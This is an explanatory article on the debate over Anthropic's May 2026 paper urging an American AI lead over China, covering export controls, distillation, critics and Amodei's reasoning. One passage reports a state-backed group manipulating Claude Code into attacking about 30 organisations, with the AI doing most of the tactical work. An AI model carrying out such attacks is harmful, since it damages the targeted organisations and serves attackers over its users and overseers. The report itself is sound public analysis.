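# The debate over Anthropic's May 2026 call for an American lead over China in AI

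## What did Anthropic publish in May 2026, and why did it start an argument?

In the policy paper *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, published on 14 May 2026, the American AI company Anthropic urged Washington to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China in AI by 2028. Critics in the United States and China attacked the paper within weeks. The argument grew in September, when Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in AI while still asking Washington to hold China back.

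### The company and its mission

Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. They said they wanted to build a company that put safety first from the start. They also held that a safety company can't lead on safety through theory and white papers alone and has to build advanced models itself. A 2023 Vox profile, *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, called this combination "the paradox at the heart of Anthropic".

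By 2026 Anthropic's Claude models were among the most capable in the world. In April the company gave only selected partners access to a model called Mythos Preview, because it could find and chain together software vulnerabilities on its own. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Gordon Goldstein judged that the company's models were becoming central to American national security.

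In the May paper, Anthropic says its mission is to "ensure that humanity navigates the transition to transformative AI safely and beneficially". The company uses "transformative AI" to mean AI powerful enough to reshape economies and the balance of power between states. The mission refers to humanity and doesn't mention any country. Anthropic brings in the United States a few lines later, where it writes that a good outcome depends partly on where the most capable systems are built first. Most of the later dispute is about whether the goal of benefiting humanity supports wanting the United States to build them first.

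### Chips, copying and open models

Developers train an AI model on specialised chips, then need more chips to run it for users. "Compute" means these chips and the processing power they supply. Anthropic regards compute as the most important ingredient in building frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. The most important firms in making these chips are in the United States and allied countries. Nvidia designs the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines TSMC uses.

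That concentration makes export controls possible. Under three successive presidents, the United States and its allies have restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Smugglers still get some chips into China, and American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. American export law covers the sale of a chip but not its remote use, so a Chinese company can legally train a model on restricted chips in a data centre in Southeast Asia. Anthropic cites Financial Times reporting that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, train their flagship models this way.

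Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Anthropic calls this a "distillation attack" when it is done on a large scale against the owner's rules, typically through thousands of fraudulent accounts. In February 2026 the company accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 such accounts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. "Attack" is a loaded word, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that shares much of Anthropic's concern, prefers "adversarial distillation" in its report *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry rejects the American accusations as groundless and calls distillation a common practice among AI companies,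 according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then run the model or alter it, including by removing the developer's safeguards. Chinese laboratories often release capable models this way. Anthropic considers this dangerous because a state or private group could use such a model for cyberattacks or work on biological weapons. The company adds that Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves.

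### What the May paper asks for

The paper is about 5,500 words long, according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic really doesn’t want the US to help China with AI*, and centres on two imagined futures. In one, Washington has tightened its controls, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead with a growing lead, and democracies write the rules for AI. In the other, Washington has failed to act, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and China gains the advantage by adopting them faster at home and selling them more cheaply abroad.

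Anthropic put the American lead in May 2026 at "at least several months", cautioning that such estimates are uncertain, and said new policy might achieve a lead of 12 to 24 months. Some coverage misreported the second figure. Sherwood News described it as a lead that the United States already had and might keep. In an AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic Warns of AI Risks in US-China Competition* (2026), it became a deadline, with America at risk of losing its lead "within 12-24 months".

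The introduction to the May paper describes Chinese firms "even overtaking America", but in the darker scenario they are still slightly behind, by a gap not obviously different from the one Anthropic estimated for 2026. At least in model quality, the future the paper warns against is therefore close to the existing situation two years on, with much more powerful AI on both sides. Neither scenario includes an agreement between the two countries to slow down.

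To reach the future it prefers, Anthropic makes three requests of American policymakers:

- Close the loopholes in chip controls. That means acting against smuggling, against Chinese use of restricted chips in foreign data centres, and against gaps in the rules on chipmaking equipment, with more money for enforcement.
- Restrict Chinese access to American models and deter distillation attacks. Anthropic suggests a law stating plainly that such attacks are illegal, and arrangements for American laboratories to share what they know about them with one another and with the government.
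- Promote the export of American AI, both hardware and models, so that other countries build on it before cheap Chinese alternatives take hold.

All three concern America's position relative to China. None would require an American company to test a model before releasing it or to delay a release. Anthropic's proposals on catastrophic risk are in a separate document, the Advanced AI Framework, which is listed beside the May paper on its policy page. In the May paper, Anthropic also supports talks on AI safety with Chinese experts "when possible" and stresses that its quarrel is with the Chinese Communist Party, not the Chinese people.

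### "AGI" and "race"

Anthropic's May paper describes 2028 as the time "when we expect transformative AI systems to have arrived". Many people learned of the paper through headlines that instead used the term AGI, short for artificial general intelligence. One example is Financial Express' *Anthropic says AGI could arrive by 2028*, which defines AGI as a system able to perform a wide range of tasks with human-like intelligence. ThePrint's *Anthropic paints two pictures of AI in 2028* (2026) was one of the few reports to keep the word "transformative". The headlines kept Anthropic's date but if anything softened its prediction, since "could arrive" is weaker than "expect".

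It is unclear how much the choice between "transformative AI" and "AGI" matters. "Transformative" describes AI's effect on the world, while "general" describes what it can do, and a system might be very capable for years before it changed much. But Anthropic also describes transformative AI as a "country of geniuses in a data center", which refers to ability and is close to what most people mean by AGI.

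Anthropic is less consistent about the word "race". It cautions that the term can give "the false impression that there is a finish line", after which one side has won for good, and it prefers to speak of an ongoing contest for advantage. Yet a few paragraphs later it describes the struggle for AI leadership as "in large part a race for compute", and it closes by hoping that democracies will be "winning in 2028". It also describes the outcome it most wants to avoid as a neck-and-neck race between American and Chinese laboratories.

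If the contest has no end, a lead in 2028 settles little, and America would have to defend it year after year. But Anthropic also argues that an advantage in compute compounds as AI systems take over more of the work of building their successors, and that the United States may now be able to "lock in" its lead. If it can, the contest would seem to have something close to an end.

### Who disagrees with whom

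Anthropic published the May paper during President Trump's state visit to Beijing, which lasted from 13 to 15 May according to CGTN's *US President Donald Trump arrives in Beijing* (2026). Congress was debating export controls at the time, so the paper's audience could act on it.

The dispute is over whether urging one country to stay ahead fits a mission to make AI safe for everyone. Many people who study AI risk worry that competitors who fear falling behind will cut their safety work. Anthropic shares this worry and concludes that America needs a lead big enough to relieve the pressure. Its critics suspect that pursuing such a lead is part of the race that creates the pressure. Anthropic's argument for an American lead resembles the one its founders made for their own company, that careful people should be at the front.

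The parties disagree about whether the United States should hold China back and, separately, whether AI development as a whole should slow down. Anthropic has come to favour both. It was still pressing for tighter export controls in July, as Nayan Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favour of "pacing", his term for slowing but not halting the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX later endorsed the essay, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Amodei still called for chip restrictions in the essay, and wrote that global pacing "will require cooperation with China".

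Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, is the most detailed critic among scholars of China. About two weeks after the May paper came out, he published *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* in his newsletter, ChinAI. It lists seven assumptions he considers unfounded, including the two-year timetable, the idea that militaries and economies will absorb new AI almost at once, and the choice of only two scenarios. He points out that in January 2025 Amodei had expected comparable AI in 2026 or 2027. Ding's position is milder than his title suggests, since he considers AI surveillance a legitimate concern and allows that chip controls might be worth the harm they do to cooperation with China. He objects that Anthropic does not acknowledge this harm.

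Safety advocates who want a slowdown object to the race more than to the forecasts. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, had already attacked the strategy in his 2024 essay *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He named Amodei as a proponent of an "entente" of democracies that would win the contest for AGI, and argued that the plan is against America's own security interests. When a congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI that November, he called an AGI race "a suicide race" in his reply, *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024). *Against racing to AGI*, an academic paper, argues that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and that its expected benefits may be smaller than supporters think. Some pressure for a slowdown comes from inside the industry. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter in 2026 that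 about 1,337 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic, had asked the American government to help them pace AI progress.

Chinese state media oppose any attempt to hold China back, and they distrust a slowdown proposed by the people attempting it. The first response was a few lines in Science and Technology Daily, a state newspaper, on 20 May. Tang and Hu (2026), in *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests*, dismissed the May paper as commercial self-protection. Liang and Hu (2026) followed ten days later with a longer attack, *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, which called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and closer to lobbying than to research. Anthropic had written in the May paper that the main voices in China calling export controls futile seemed to be Communist Party officials and state media. Rather than argue that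 export controls were futile, these writers expressly set aside the merits of the proposals and attacked the company's motives. The Global Times, another state-backed newspaper, took a similar line in September, when it described Amodei's slowdown essay as a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China.

American opponents of any AI slowdown want the United States to lead. On 14 September, President Trump called efforts to make his administration slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, WYSO reported. Two days later, Elliot Leavy (2026) took the president's side in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, published in the British magazine UnHerd. This camp had less to object to in May, because Anthropic's request to promote American AI abroad was already part of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, as Ding notes.

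## Why does Anthropic say an American lead serves safety?

Anthropic's May paper gives two kinds of reason for wanting the United States ahead. Some concern what the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) would do with very capable AI. Others concern racing, and would apply to any two closely matched rivals. The company moves between the two kinds with little warning, although they support somewhat different policies.

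### The argument in six steps

Anthropic doesn't number its premises. Put in order, Anthropic's reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Whoever builds the strongest AI systems shapes the rules for them. Anthropic expects the political system behind the leading models to influence how the whole world develops and uses AI, and so whether the technology is safe and whose interests it serves.
2. AI removes an old limit on repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to do the watching and punishing, and Anthropic thinks powerful AI may let them do without.
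3. A close race makes people careless. If Chinese laboratories are level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.
4. A large lead gives democracies time to set rules. In the better of Anthropic's two scenarios, American laboratories make a leap in 2028 as big as the one to Mythos Preview, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic calls the interval "critical breathing room".
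5. A large lead also gives leverage over Beijing. Anthropic thinks the prospects for safety talks are best "when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage", and expects that advantage to help Washington win Chinese cooperation on AI governance and trade.
6. Widening the lead is therefore a safety policy.

Anthropic says the purpose of an American lead is to keep authoritarian governments from leading in AI and to protect the national security of democracies. It never says outright that a lead serves safety. That link comes from its passages on racing and on talks with China. Anthropic asks for a "safe, near-term lead" but doesn't explain what would make a lead unsafe.

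### Which steps are about China

The point about human enforcers comes from Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which argued that autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. Amodei also warned that AI tools need so few operators that a democratic government could use them to get round the safeguards that stop its army and intelligence services from turning on its own citizens. He ranked democracies second, after the CCP, among the actors he feared. Anthropic left this out of the May paper. The premise about enforcers therefore favours an American lead only for someone who also trusts American institutions to hold up better than Chinese ones, which is a reasonable judgement about politics rather than about AI.

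It is also unclear how a lead would help people living under the CCP. Even in Anthropic's better scenario, China gets each new capability a year or two late. Amodei thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome inside China, and that rival powers could each repress their own populations even if none could conquer the others. A lead of 12 to 24 months would postpone that outcome and might limit how far Beijing could spread it abroad. To prevent it, the democracies would need a permanent lead, or the kind of containment Amodei hopes a dominant coalition of them could achieve.

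The first premise, about who shapes the rules, is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own darker scenario. In that scenario, authoritarian governments shape the norms even though Chinese models are slightly worse, because of faster adoption and cheap exports. If a country can set the rules with weaker models, then having the best model doesn't decide who sets them. Anthropic partly concedes this. It divides the contest into four fronts: the intelligence of the models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and resilience, meaning political stability during the economic upheaval. It considers intelligence the most important but "not sufficient".

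### Which steps are about racing

The claim that a close race makes people careless would apply equally to two democracies or two companies in San Francisco, so it doesn't depend on China being authoritarian. Anthropic adds that Chinese laboratories have weaker safety practices, but the claim would hold even if they didn't.

If nobody feared China's government, the first two premises would be much weaker. The racing premise would still be a reason to prefer a wide gap to a narrow one, but it wouldn't matter which country was in front, and a joint slowdown would relieve the pressure just as well. If the CCP were everything Anthropic fears but close competition had no effect on anyone's safety work, there would still be an ordinary national security case for staying ahead, but a lead would do nothing to make American models behave as their developers intend.

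To call the lead a safety policy in that sense, Anthropic needs to claim that a close race causes carelessness and that a large lead gives the leader useful time. The premise about leverage over Beijing helps the argument but isn't necessary, because the leader would still have that time if Chinese officials never negotiated.

However, the extra time from a lead improves safety only if somebody uses it for that. In the May paper, Anthropic says democracies will use the time to set "rules and norms". It doesn't say that any laboratory will release a model later or test it for longer because China is further behind. American developers would still be racing one another, and a two-year lead over DeepSeek wouldn't reduce the pressure on Anthropic from OpenAI. Amodei answered this objection in earlier essays and interviews, but the May paper leaves his answer out.

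### Overtaken, or a few months ahead?

In the May paper's introduction, China overtakes America, but in its darker scenario, Chinese models still trail. These are different dangers, even if the mismatch is just loose drafting, and some of the premises support one while the rest support the other.

If the danger is that China takes the lead, the United States has averted it for now and needs only to keep whatever lead it has, so a gap of 12 to 24 months would be extra protection. If the danger is a close race, even a steady lead of a few months is dangerous, and that was already the situation when Anthropic published. The heading of the second scenario favours the close-race reading, since it calls the Chinese AI sector "neck-and-neck", and The Decoder summarised the scenario as near-parity. On that reading, Anthropic is arguing against merely keeping the existing lead.

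Amodei's January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, suggests how the two might fit together. He argued that parity in AI wouldn't last. Even if the United States and China had equally good models, he thought, China could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses, and with its large industrial base it might then take a commanding lead in everything. In this way, a country with slightly worse models could still become the more powerful one. The May paper makes a similar but weaker argument, that faster adoption could let China make up for less intelligent models. This explains why Anthropic treats a Chinese laboratory six months behind as a serious threat, though it doesn't fully justify the introduction, which describes Chinese AI firms catching up to the frontier.

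### How Anthropic came to this position

Anthropic warned about AI races before it argued for an American lead. In March 2023, its *Core views on AI safety* said that rapid progress might set off competitive races and lead "corporations or nations" to deploy AI systems they couldn't trust. It didn't mention China. Anthropic said it generally didn't publish its research on making models more capable, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, Amodei said the delay had lasted about six months, partly because the company wasn't sure it wanted to be the one to start a race.

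People disagree about how firm this commitment was. Critics quoted in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, say that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models. The company later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, and the critics say it never clearly acknowledged a change of policy. The 2023 written statement was more hedged than that, as Anthropic called its position a balancing act and argued that safety researchers must not fall far behind the frontier.

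Amodei brought China into the argument in October 2024, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the good that AI could do. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace on its own, and proposed an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would then use its military superiority as a stick and a share in the benefits of AI as a carrot to draw in more countries, until its worst adversaries found it better to "give up competing with democracies" than to fight a stronger opponent. He compared the offer of shared benefits to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology, and hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991". Tegmark attacked this plan as a delusion.

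The entente has much in common with the May paper, including the leverage over Beijing. It also shows how far Anthropic's public tone had moved since 2023, when the company didn't want to speed up progress in capabilities. By late 2024 its chief executive was recommending that democracies scale quickly.

Amodei took the idea into American politics on January 6, 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump's second inauguration. *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025), written with Matt Pottinger, who had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, urged the new administration to establish a historic advantage for "the U.S. and the free world". Later that month DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to American ones at a lower cost, and many commentators took it as proof that export controls had failed. Amodei replied that R1 made the controls "even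 more existentially important". He reasoned that when training becomes more efficient, companies spend the savings on smarter models, so each chip is worth more to whoever has it.

He then described two possible worlds. If China could obtain millions of advanced chips, the world would be bipolar, with both countries having transformative AI. If it couldn't, the world would be unipolar, at least for a time, and because AI can help build better AI, the temporary lead might become lasting. Which world came about would depend on whether export controls were well enforced. Jeffrey Ding, in ChinAI, treats this essay as an earlier version of the May paper's two scenarios, which it closely resembles. Amodei added in a footnote that he wanted to keep China from military dominance, not to deny it the medical and scientific benefits of AI.

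None of these pieces explained how someone who feared races could favour trying to win one. Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, asked Amodei that question in February 2025, and his reply is still the clearest account of how the lead is supposed to produce safety. Amodei said that if the two countries are evenly matched, it will be rational for both to keep pushing, whatever the risks. If America is two years ahead, "maybe we can spend six months of those two years" making American systems safe and still be in front.

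He also said that Western companies wouldn't waste the lead by racing one another, because they could all be brought under the same law, and each could take precautions knowing that the others had to do the same. No law binds both Washington and Beijing. He called the plan a guess, conceded that "it may be futile", and thought a lead of more than two years wasn't feasible. Because the lead would run out, he said, some form of international governance would eventually be necessary, and he wanted the United States to negotiate it from strength. He said the plan was not to "crush our adversaries", which he doubted would work.

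In March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he supported the dialogue with China that the Biden administration had begun, though he wasn't especially optimistic about it. He said that strong evidence of imminent danger from AI itself might make more cooperation possible. He thought then that evidence of a shared threat might change Beijing's mind, which differs from the May 2026 paper's account of leverage because a country doesn't need a lead to produce such evidence.

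### Chhabra's testimony

On 2 December 2025, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He had coordinated the Biden administration's strategy for technology competition with China, and told the senators that that administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough.

Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, argued that the country that leads in AI will shape the global order of the century. He acknowledged that China has advantages in energy and industry. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added, and its manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice the size of America's. He said China lags seriously in only one of the resources needed for frontier AI, which is compute. He estimated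 that the best American-designed chips are about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones and that their production is perhaps a hundred times larger. His main point to the senators was that access to chips and chipmaking tools is the most important thing Washington can control.

He made four recommendations:

- Keep advanced chips from China, including Nvidia's H200 and others close in performance to its newest generation.
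- Tighten the rules on chipmaking equipment, and bring the allies' rules up to the American standard.
- Stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips and frontier models remotely. Anthropic had already cut off companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based.
- Agree with allies on voluntary standards for "trusted AI", which might begin by urging developers to test models before release and publish the results.

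The first three reappear in the May paper. The fourth, the only one about testing models before release, does not.

Chhabra wanted America and its allies to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He did not mention using any of that lead to be more cautious, the pressure that a close race puts on safety work, or talks with Beijing. He presented safety mainly as a selling point: Chinese laboratories disclose less about their testing, so a common standard would lead allied countries to prefer American models. A hearing on countering China was perhaps not the occasion for the rest of the argument, but a senator who knew Anthropic's position only from this testimony would have heard a case for American power much like the one a defence contractor might make.

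Chhabra also told the committee about an espionage campaign Anthropic had detected in September 2025. A group that the company judged to be backed by the Chinese state had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into attacking about 30 organisations, with the AI carrying out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. He offered this as proof that the stakes were no longer speculative. The campaign is good evidence that Chinese state hackers will use advanced AI, but it gives weaker support to the case for an American lead, because the attackers were using an American model and a wider gap between the two countries' laboratories wouldn't have stopped them.

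### The last statement before the May paper

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, Amodei admitted that taking time to build AI carefully is "in genuine tension" with the need for democracies to stay ahead. He considered it "fundamentally untenable" to stop the technology or even slow it substantially, a view he would revise by September. If every company in the democracies slowed down, he wrote, authoritarian countries would carry on.

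He did see a way to achieve "a slight moderation". The democracies would deny China chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years, the longest he thought the effect could last. That would give them a buffer they could "spend" on building AI more carefully. Regulation and industry standards would govern the competition between their own companies. Both parts are necessary, because without common rules a company that used the buffer would lose to the others.

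The May paper includes only half of this essay's plan. It covers the controls, the leverage and the danger of a close race, but omits the half that turns a lead into safety, including the use of the buffer and the limits on what democracies may do with AI. It also leaves out Amodei's earlier estimate that no lead could exceed two years, and in its better scenario the lead is still growing in 2028. Anthropic does support regulation elsewhere, so the omissions are a matter of emphasis and not proof that it had changed its mind.

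### The case at its strongest

Opponents of safety laws in Washington often argue that such laws would hand victory to China. Amodei told Schneider that this argument is "absolutely correct", though many safety advocates treat it as a lobbyist's excuse. If he is right, advocates need an answer to it, such as a treaty. But a treaty would require two hostile powers to give up something of immense economic and military value, with no authority above them to enforce the agreement. Amodei guessed that agreements might make things 10 per cent safer, which he said was well worth having. For the rest, he thought America would need a large enough lead to regulate itself and still be ahead.

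A country can gain a lead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Speeding up uses time that safety work needs. Holding the rival back widens the gap without requiring anyone in America to hurry, which is why Amodei emphasizes chip export controls so heavily, though he accepted that some acceleration would be needed too. For someone who fears both a Chinese lead and careless American companies, export controls look like a rare measure that helps with both.

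The argument also holds for most levels of difficulty in making AI safe. If the problem is fairly hard, developers need time, and a lead gives them some. If it is easy, the main question is who controls the technology, so the case for a lead rests mostly on the reasons about the CCP. The argument fails only if the problem is so hard that six extra months make no difference. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that if AI safety proved close to unsolvable, its job would be to raise the alarm and perhaps to help bring about a halt, and that it should act as though this might be the situation until it had good evidence otherwise.

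The limited release of Mythos Preview is probably the best example of a lead helping, because it gave Anthropic's partners time to repair flaws that the model could find. According to Anthropic, the makers of the Firefox browser used the model to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that a Chinese laboratory with the same model would have given the CCP first use of it. A developer can also use a lead to hold a model back, which made sense here because attackers had nothing as good. If a Chinese company had been about to publish an equally capable open-weight model, the delay would have protected very little. Anthropic also needed to be ahead of its American competitors, or confident that they would be equally careful.

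Amodei and Chhabra between them also explain why a safety-minded company should speak publicly about China. In their view, silence would not slow the race, because the two governments and the other laboratories are already in it. Silence would leave the "China will beat us" objection unanswered, so safety bills would keep failing because of it, and it would leave the debate over chip sales to people who want to sell chips. Amodei has been scathing about the claim that America wins by spreading its technology to China, which he likened to selling North Korea nuclear weapons and boasting that Boeing made the casings.

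In the summer of 2026, Chhabra asked where China would be if there had never been any controls. He was speaking on a Stanford podcast, the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. He said China has the engineers and the electricity and lacks only the chips, so without controls it might very well be in the lead. Nobody can check this claim. But if he is right, a laboratory that had stayed out of the argument to avoid intensifying a race might have helped bring about a closer one, with the more secretive competitor in front.

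This is a good argument for speaking about China, but a weaker one for doing so the way Anthropic did in May. The plan needs both export controls and AI regulation, and the May paper asks Washington only for export controls. Amodei had complained in January that American policymakers were largely rejecting both. Export controls are easier to argue for in a Congress worried about Chinese power. If Congress passed only those, the United States would have its buffer, but its companies would be free to use that time to develop AI faster.

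## How dangerous would a Chinese lead be?

Anthropic counts a Chinese lead "among the greatest threats to a successful transition" to transformative AI. It expects such a lead, or even near-parity, to make repression easier and spread it abroad, shift the military balance toward China, and put careless labs at the frontier of AI. The evidence for these dangers is uneven. China's repression at home is well documented, and the Chinese models that governments have tested mostly have weaker safeguards against misuse than American ones. The claim that new AI reaches the battlefield within weeks is much less well supported, except perhaps for cyberattacks. Much of the harm could also happen even if China stayed behind.

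### Repression at home and abroad

The May paper's main example is Xinjiang, the region of north-western China where the state has detained and closely watched Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. Security agencies there combined facial recognition, biometric records and communications monitoring, which Anthropic says allowed repression "at a scale that humans alone could not achieve". The company expects frontier AI to make such systems cheaper, more pervasive and more sophisticated. It adds that Chinese exports of surveillance technology have already helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent.

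Jeffrey Ding, who has covered AI surveillance in ChinAI for years, doesn't contest the record in Xinjiang. He objects to the inference that China keeping pace in AI would lead to entrenched repression around the world.

Even inside China, many surveillance systems have been "fragmented and imperfect", according to testimony published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023). The testimony also warned against taking comfort from this. China's early internet controls were patchy too, but the party later achieved a degree of control that many people had thought impossible. Better AI could plausibly close some of the gaps, since no police force can watch all its footage or read all the messages it intercepts.

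Part of the fear about exports is that China promotes its rules along with its equipment. In Global Voices' *How China's model of internet censorship is getting traction in Asia* (2025), researchers from the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 noted that the Cyberspace Administration of China, which helps write the country's guidelines on generative AI, also belongs to the Communist Party's propaganda apparatus. China signs agreements on AI tools with countries along its Digital Silk Road, a programme of digital projects abroad, and recommends its approach to governing AI as best practice. The researchers expect more governments to adopt Chinese-style controls as a result.

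Ding considers this kind of reasoning technological determinism, the belief that a technology brings a political system with it. Many Americans once expected the internet to make China democratic, and he thinks Anthropic is repeating their mistake in the opposite direction. He quotes *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda* (Mueller and Yoo, 2023), a study of China's role in setting internet standards.

The study is about internet protocols, not AI. Its main case is New IP, a new core protocol that the Chinese company Huawei proposed at a United Nations agency and that critics saw as a way to build censorship into the network. Mueller and Yoo argued that New IP would have added little to China's power, because China already controls its internet through licensing, state-run gateways, liability for platforms and real-name registration. They also doubted that New IP would have let other governments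 copy China, because the technology depends on institutions and can't replace them. For example, a protocol that attaches a personal identifier to everything a user sends is of little use in a country whose internet providers don't keep accurate subscriber records.

Some of this carries over to AI. A facial recognition system needs cameras, a database of identified faces and police who will act on a match, and a weak state may lack all of these. But Anthropic worries that AI will replace the people who carry out repression. If a model can do the work of thousands of analysts and censors, a government can buy some of the capacity that China spent decades building. New IP did not offer this, so the analogy is weakest for the most distinctive part of Anthropic's argument.

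The quoted passage also makes a narrower claim than Ding's use of it suggests. Mueller and Yoo doubted that Chinese infrastructure would increase repression among governments "that have not already embraced authoritarianism". Anthropic's complaint about exports concerns governments that are already authoritarian. Mueller and Yoo's research is therefore a poor reply to the fear that Chinese AI will make existing dictators more effective, though it is a good reply to anyone who expects Chinese AI to turn democracies into dictatorships.

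*The Beijing Effect*, a law article on the Digital Silk Road, argues that governments in emerging economies ask for Chinese infrastructure and imitate Chinese data rules because they want development and control over their own data. It rejects the idea that China simply exports its values along with the infrastructure. If buyers' demand matters this much, an American lead at the frontier won't remove it, though cheaper American products might compete for it.

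Chinese models can carry political content more directly. American government testers found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). But customers can change an open-weight model. Ding mentions that Perplexity, an American AI company, offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to remove the censorship.

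China did not need to lead in AI to build its surveillance system in Xinjiang or to sell surveillance technology abroad. Chinese police built the Xinjiang system with facial recognition and databases, and a foreign government that wants to track dissidents needs a product that works, even if it isn't the best in the world. Repression is therefore a better argument for competing with China's exports than for maintaining a particular gap between the two countries' best models. A lead would matter more if fully automated repression needed frontier AI, which is possible but unproven.

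### Would new AI reach the battlefield in weeks?

Anthropic reports that strategists in China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), hope to use AI to catch up with the American military and eventually surpass it. The company says the PLA already buys commercial systems, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles and for hacking. It also claims that when a model gains a new ability in autonomous targeting or in finding software flaws, the government that controls the model can deploy that ability "in weeks, not years".

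If this is right, even a brief Chinese lead could be dangerous, but Anthropic's evidence for the claim is thin. According to Ding, the company cites a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. Ukraine has been fighting for its survival, so it has had an unusually strong reason to skip procedure. A peacetime army may take far longer to accept a new system. Ding adds that AI's role in drones has been overhyped, and that armies must still solve many problems before they can use AI drones at scale.

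Ding's larger objection comes from history. AI is a general-purpose technology, one with uses across the whole economy, like electricity. For his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he studied more than ten such technologies and found that they took a long time to spread. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and it changed them mainly through communications, transport and logistics, and less through new weapons. By analogy, AI's main military effects may not come from drone swarms, and they will probably appear well after 2028.

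Anthropic's darker scenario requires China to put AI to use faster than America, and Ding disputes that it would. China has strong cloud computing companies such as Alibaba, yet Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. He also thinks the American military probably leads the world in working with private technology firms to adopt their technology. In a forthcoming paper, he measures how efficiently each country shares technology, facilities and personnel between civilian industry and the military, and finds China well behind America.

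China's slow adoption of cloud computing is evidence against the common view that the Chinese state can order a technology into use overnight, but it is an imperfect guide to AI. A factory owner may see no reason to rent computing power, but a security ministry with a large budget may still want to buy a model that finds flaws in foreign networks. Beijing could equip a few hacking units quickly even if it is slow to modernise thousands of small firms.

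The historical argument is also a reason not to expect too much from an American lead. If AI takes ten years or more to change national power, a rival that gets each model a year or two late has plenty of time to put it to use. Ding similarly concludes that export controls have fewer benefits and greater downsides if AI's effects take decades.

Anthropic's best reply is that AI may spread faster than earlier technologies. Electricity spread slowly because people had to redesign factories, train workers and reorganise companies around it. AI might be able to do some of that work itself. A model that writes software can help connect itself to old databases, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors, could bring better systems sooner. If AI does more of the adapting, past experience is a weaker guide to how long adoption takes.

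Ding accepts that self-improving AI could be different, but he points to an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time, the team spent every Friday cleaning up poor-quality AI output. Their main job became designing environments for AI agents and building feedback loops to monitor them. If three specialists at an AI company had to change their work this much, he argues, an economy or an army will need far longer to adapt.

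One reader commented under the post that Ding had given the possibility of rapid improvement a single sentence and otherwise dismissed it. The criticism has some merit. Fridays spent cleaning up bad code reflect the limits of particular models, and better models might make this unnecessary. Other obstacles are harder to automate. Even with better software, an army would still have to decide when officers may trust a system, who answers for its mistakes and which older weapons to give up, though it might decide faster in a war.

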